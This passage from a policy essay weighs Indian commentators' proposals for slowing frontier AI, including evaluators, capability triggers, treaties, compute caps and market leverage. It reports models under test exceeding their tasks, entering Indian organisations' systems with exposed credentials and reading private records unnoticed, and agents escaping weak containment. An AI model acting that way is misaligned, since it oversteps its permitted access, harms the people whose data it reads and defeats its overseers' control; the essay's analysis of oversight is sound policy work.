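Other Indian commentators accept the IT ministry's premise that India builds no frontier models, but they conclude that India should help limit them. Most wrote within three weeks of Amodei's essay. Their proposals range from better incident reports to a treaty, and only MK explicitly calls for a pause.

### Harm that crosses borders

These commentators argue that a frontier model can harm people in countries that had no part in making it, and that those people can't vote for the governments that regulate its maker. They conclude that those people should have a say in how fast such models develop and under what checks. MK wants countries outside the frontier companies to be heard "before they absorb the disruption". Ajay Kumar, in his Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction*, warns that most of the world risks becoming a mere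 "decision-taker".

This establishes that India has a stake. The case for India supporting a slowdown also depends on slower development reducing the harm and on India's support making a slowdown more likely. The commentators say much less about these two points.

They also differ on how much weight to give the worst predictions. Ajay Kumar opens with the possibility of human extinction within the decade. MK thinks governments should not base policy on one researcher's worst case, but also should not wait for the worst case while smaller failures keep happening. MK's approach is more likely to persuade a ministry, because officials can investigate a smaller failure such as a break-in.

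The best-known victims of such break-ins in September, Hugging Face and RubyGems, were not Indian, but on 15 October India's cyber agency published an advisory, rated "critical", about break-ins at Indian organisations (listed in CERT-In's *Advisories*). Several AI developers had told the agency that their models had entered these organisations' live systems during research and testing. The models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in with passwords and other credentials that the organisations had left exposed, for example in public code. None of the organisations noticed the intrusions, which the developers found in internal reviews and chose to report.

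CERT-In is part of the IT ministry, whose officials had said three and a half weeks earlier that India had no reason to pause its research. The advisory shows that Indian organisations were already bearing some of the risk of testing frontier AI, without having agreed to it or known about it. This doesn't contradict the officials, since Indian research did not cause the break-ins.

The agency also described criminals who attacked Indian targets for money using freely available AI hacking tools. The time between the first entry and the final damage fell from days to a few hours. Victims who had only partly repaired their systems suffered larger attacks within days.

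*Black October Gets Worse* (Pereira, 2026) says smaller Indian lenders reportedly lost 300 crore rupees (roughly $33 million) to cyberattacks in two months. The figure is second-hand, and it doesn't show how much AI contributed because it covers cyberattacks in general.

Japan and South Korea suffered more visibly. Sim and Teo (2026), in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, attribute the wave of attacks there to AI. Gonzalez (2026), in *Companies in Japan, South Korea hit by major cyberattacks*, wrote more cautiously that the attacks raised concerns about AI. According to *Japón declara una emergencia en el ciberespacio ante una ola de ataques* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE carried by ABC Color, the attacks on Japan began in July and hit companies, emergency services and public bodies, but nobody had yet confirmed that the attackers used AI. The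 Indian evidence is smaller in scale but better on this point, because it comes from the developers' admissions and CERT-In's forensic work.

The break-ins by models under test are a good argument for outside evaluators, who might have insisted on safer tests. The criminal attacks are a weaker argument for a slowdown, because the tools are already public and would stay public even if every frontier company stopped work. CERT-In also found that the weaknesses behind all these incidents were conventional, and Indian organisations can fix those themselves. But fixing them takes time, and a small lender that needs a year to secure its passwords is safer if attackers' tools improve slowly during that year.

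### What the commentators propose

Under MK's plan, frontier companies would let independent evaluators see their training systems, safety practices and incident reports, and governments would agree on levels of capability that trigger extra tests or a temporary halt. MK prefers such levels to arguments about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human mental work) because that term has no agreed definition. India would open talks with the US, China and other frontier states on a limited agreement, with outside inspection and a fixed review date.

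The evaluators closely resemble those in Amodei's plan, and Anthropic has already agreed to admit some. The halt goes further than the company leaders wanted. MK writes that a call for a pause now has support inside the American AI industry, but Amodei asked for a slowdown, and in November he rejected a pause outright. India could probably count on Anthropic's support for inspections but not for a general halt.

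MK does not say where the levels should be. A usable trigger has to be something evaluators can measure before anyone gets hurt, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. Governments could also base a trigger on behaviour. If a model escaped from its test environment, the company would stop that line of work until evaluators understood why. Such a halt could last a while. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) says OpenAI had a full picture of what its agents had done only after about two months and a disclosure by Hugging Face.

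Ravindran and Joshi think the company ran so many powerful agents in a system too weak to contain them partly because investors have put enormous sums into frontier AI on the promise of general intelligence. They want independent checks, tiered rules on access to AI systems, and compulsory incident reports. Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired the committee that drafted the government's AI guidelines. He and Joshi consider the guidelines thoughtful but think India still lacks experts whose daily job is to measure, monitor and inspect AI.

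Compulsory reports look especially worthwhile after CERT-In's advisory. The agency knows about the Indian break-ins only because some developers looked for them and chose to report them. It cannot tell how many others looked but did not report what they found, or never looked.

Ajay Kumar has the most developed idea for a law. He points out that the European Union's AI Act mainly regulates how people use an AI system, but a system's abilities can change while its use stays the same. In his example, a customer-service AI learns to spot mistakes in the organisation and starts correcting them on its own. He wants India to consider rules that tighten testing, oversight and the evidence required for deployment as systems become more capable. He compares this with the handling of nuclear material and with biosafety levels, which set laboratory precautions according to how dangerous a germ is.

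The biosafety comparison works well in that the scale depends on the hazard, not on which country owns the laboratory. It works less well because a laboratory that orders a virus usually knows what it is getting, while a company finds out what a model can do only during or after training, and users may discover further abilities months later. Ajay Kumar partly allows for this by asking for continuous monitoring and for officials with delegated authority to act at once. He cites as precedents the emergency authorisation of medicines and the aviation procedures that let a regulator act when a new fault appears.

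He does not expect AI's advance to stop, and he never asks for a slower pace as such. But his rules would delay the release of the strongest models in India, because companies need time to meet stricter requirements. The rules would slow training only if they applied before a model was finished, and India could not easily impose them that early on a company in San Francisco.

The economist Nitin Desai is a former senior UN official who helped to organise the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. His Business Standard article *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026) puts international control first. He argues that the government must promote and take part in a negotiated global consensus that keeps AI under control, so that its development "does not undermine humanity". He mentions proposals for a treaty to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) but does not specify what the consensus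 should contain.

Desai's other priorities partly concern who owns the models and whose opinions they reflect. When he asked a Chinese model about Tiananmen in 1989, it declined to answer. Another gave a balanced answer to a political question in English and a pro-Chinese one in Chinese. He therefore wants Indian models relatively free of control by owners and governments, and does not want India to depend on compute abroad. A slowdown could make AI safer without resolving these concerns, and an Indian model free of political bias could still be unsafe.

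Desai's consensus would also be slow. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, but binding targets for rich countries did not take effect until 2005. On that schedule, a process begun in 2026 would produce its first binding limits in 2039. That delay is a reason to start with something narrower, such as shared incident reports.

Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) is more optimistic about domestic law. It argues that Indian legislation could begin to shape AI safety immediately and serve as an example of inclusive governance for other emerging economies. This plan has an advantage over those of MK and Desai because India can pass a law without waiting for the United States or China. But other countries would take time to follow India's example, and by early December the Indian government had not even published its consultation paper.

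### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

MK raises the most serious objection to MK's own proposal: American and Chinese companies could use a pause to preserve their lead. If governments agreed that nobody may train a model beyond the level the best American companies have reached, Indian developers could reach that level but never pass it. The American companies would keep their customers, chips and profits, and possibly stronger models finished just before the deadline and used only internally. The leading countries and companies would also write most of the agreement.

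India has long considered the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory and has never signed it. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and India first tested one in 1974. India would raise the same objection, with good reason, to an AI agreement that let companies keep whatever they had built by a certain date and forbade everyone else to build it.

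The comparison fails for most of the proposals above. The nuclear treaty mainly restrains countries that don't have the weapons, and international inspectors spend most of their time in those countries. MK's inspectors would work inside the companies with the strongest models, and the burden would fall on the US and China. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties. If so, that is partly because the leading countries would have to restrain themselves.

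One reply to the objection is to write rules that bind only those in the lead. Founding Fuel's *India’s AI Gambit*, written before OpenAI released GPT-5, proposes that India rally the Global South behind an "AI of Humanity Agreement". The agreement would bar anyone from using more than 10^28 operations to train a model, and would separately cap the compute used to run one. The training cap was about 100,000 times what Indian language models used at the time. Sarvam's larger model has since reduced that ratio to about 14,000, so it would still be years before the cap constrained Indian developers.

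But a cap of 10^28 operations would not slow the leaders either. If Nvidia H100 chips ran at 40% of their top speed, a training run of that size would take about 7 billion GPU-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips, roughly the number OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, would need eight years. Newer chips might cut this to three or four. To slow anyone in 2026, the cap would have to be perhaps ten times lower, at 10^27, which is still more than a thousand times what Sarvam used. So a cap that restrains only the leaders is possible, at least for now, but it has to be close to the amount of computation they currently use, and they will resist a cap at that level.

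A fixed cap would eventually constrain Indian developers too. To address this, MK proposes a temporary agreement with a fixed review date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a 25-year term, after which its members had to decide its future, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Because a review date guarantees only that members will meet, India would be better protected by an agreement that expired unless all its members, including those behind the frontier, voted to renew it.

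If companies know that limits will end on a certain day, they can buy chips and prepare training runs in the meantime, and progress could jump when the limits end. An agreement could address this by lifting limits in stages as safety tests improve, but somebody would have to judge the tests, which would reopen the argument about who is in charge.

MK's remaining reply is that restraint should be paired with wider access, computing for public purposes, and systems in local languages, since otherwise "a pause would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent for such a bargain. India stayed out until rich countries agreed to pay for poorer ones to switch to substitutes, and joined in 1992. The protocol also gave developing countries more time to comply.

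The parallel with the ozone treaty is closer than the one with nuclear weapons, because India accepted a limit in return for money and technology. It is imperfect because the substitutes for the restricted chemicals were mostly safer for the ozone layer, so sharing them served the treaty's purpose, while sharing the strongest AI models could defeat the purpose of a slowdown. The access India asks for would have to be limited to models that have passed their tests, or to compute for translation, health and similar uses.

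The objection is a good reason for India to refuse a slowdown that lacks those terms, and a reason to help draft one that includes them. A limit on the leaders' speed would narrow their lead over India, while a permanent ceiling or an expensive licence could preserve it.

### What India could bargain with

Responding to the June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, Yadav (2026) argues in *The fable lesson* that India's strength is the size of its market. India has more AI users and developers than any country except the US and China, and its developers are the second-largest group of contributors to AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Yadav thinks no global AI company can ignore a market this large, and that because India and these companies need each other, India has real bargaining power.

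He is right about the users, but bargaining power depends on what each side would lose. OpenAI has a huge number of users in India but struggles to get them to pay. If it withdrew, it would lose future customers and a lot of current usage, but little current revenue. Indian software firms that build on its models would lose work within days.

India has nevertheless shown that it will block a popular foreign product. In June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, it banned TikTok, which had about 200 million Indian users. Indians moved to other video apps. The substitutes for American frontier models are weaker or Chinese, so a threat to block Anthropic's or OpenAI's models would be harder to believe.

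A smaller demand would be more credible. DQIndia's *India can export AI trust as a service* quotes a speaker from the Future of Life Institute who recommends Italy as a model. Italy blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy, and OpenAI added data controls for users everywhere. The speaker says this took a week, but Italians got the service back after about four weeks, which is still quick. However, adding a privacy setting costs a company very little compared with delaying its next model, which could cost billions of dollars.

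Aviation, one of Ajay Kumar's examples of adaptive regulation, is a better precedent for safety. Countries that only buy a technology can slow its maker if enough of them refuse an unsafe product together. India makes no large airliners, but on 12 March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, its regulator grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, a day before the American regulator did. Many other countries grounded it that week. American airlines could not carry passengers on the plane again for more than a year and a half, and Boeing stopped making it for several months.

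For AI, the same approach would mean that India and other large buyers allow a new frontier model into their markets only after independent tests. If India did this alone, companies would probably release the model elsewhere and keep training at full speed, and Indian users would fall behind. If the European Union, Japan, Brazil and Indonesia did it too, companies would lose so many customers by skipping the tests that they would have to plan for them. This would still regulate releases more than training, which it would slow only indirectly, by delaying the revenue that pays for the next run.

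India's engineers could do some of the testing. DQIndia expects a large market for testing and verification and thinks India could become "the world's auditor". Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world. The IndiaAI Mission already has a body called the IndiaAI Safety Institute, but it needs staff, money and access to frontier models. Access is the hardest to get because companies decide who gets it and the US government can interfere, as it briefly did with Britain's institute. India can probably contribute most by using skills that American evaluators lack, such as testing whether a model that refuses to help a hacker in English also refuses in Bengali.

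Data centres give India a different kind of influence. Companies could evade a slowdown by moving their training to a country outside the agreement. India's centres could draw about 1.6 GW in August, enough in total for a frontier training run, though they are scattered and mostly serve other customers. As larger sites open, the countries that want a slowdown will need India to promise not to host runs that break the rules. India could prepare by requiring operators to report any customer that trains a model above a set amount of compute. Such a rule would affect few Indian developers, and both American and Chinese negotiators would have reason to value it.

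India's diplomatic position is useful but easy to overrate. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, a junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, said India was committed to AI that is "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive" (IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)). India talks to both Washington and Beijing, as MK's plan requires, but the two governments have had their own channel on AI since September and do not need a go-between. MK also warns India not to claim leadership it has not shown, since the government has never publicly argued that some technical progress may need to slow.

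Ajay Kumar proposes a more realistic role for India, which is to organise countries outside the US and China to share information, develop technical verification and agree on common safeguards. Together they would then press the US and China to accept them. Ministers and safety experts discussed a similar idea at a session of the February summit, considering how developing countries could act together and avoid remaining "rule-takers", according to the Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*. The summit's declaration included none of what they discussed.

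India would also have to decide how to use its influence. Yadav wants to use the market to secure lasting access to powerful AI, while MK wants India to press for restraint. Both demands would go to the same companies, which could grant one to avoid the other. India could combine the demands by asking for new models on the same day as American customers, once independent evaluators have approved the models.

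### Parliament and public opinion

No Indian party seems to have taken a position on the pace of frontier AI, partly because of timing. Both Houses of Parliament adjourned on 13 August and did not meet again until 30 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Parliament’s shortest winter session since 2014 draws criticism from Opposition leaders* (2026), so they were not sitting when Amodei published his essay, when the ministry replied to it, or when CERT-In issued its advisory. The winter session is to start on 21 December and last ten days (Outlook India's *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21*), which leaves little time for a debate on AI.

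Outside Parliament, politicians' arguments about AI in 2026 were over sovereign models and the management of the February summit. Calling for a slowdown would be awkward for either large party. The governing BJP has promised Indians more AI, and Congress would risk looking opposed to jobs and investment if it asked for less. Either could support limits on foreign companies without asking Indian ones to slow down, as MK suggests, but neither has done so.

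The subject is most likely to come up in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, where members of several parties examine the IT ministry's work. Its 17 topics for 2026-27 include AI safety controls, ethical standards and guardrails for AI development, according to Rediff's *Parliamentary Panel To Tackle Social Media, AI, Cybersecurity* (2026). The mention of development is important because the law Vaishnaw has described deals mainly with use. The committee can question officials and publish recommendations, though the government need not follow them. It could usefully ask which companies' models entered Indian systems, and whether the victims have been able to find out what the models read.

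Public opinion is harder to judge. Yadav cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the US. About two fifths of India's workers are in agriculture, so the Indian figure almost certainly describes office workers or people who answer surveys online. It also measures use, which is a poor guide to how fast people want AI to develop. Someone who relies on an AI model every day may want a better one soon, or may have seen enough mistakes to want its developers to take longer.
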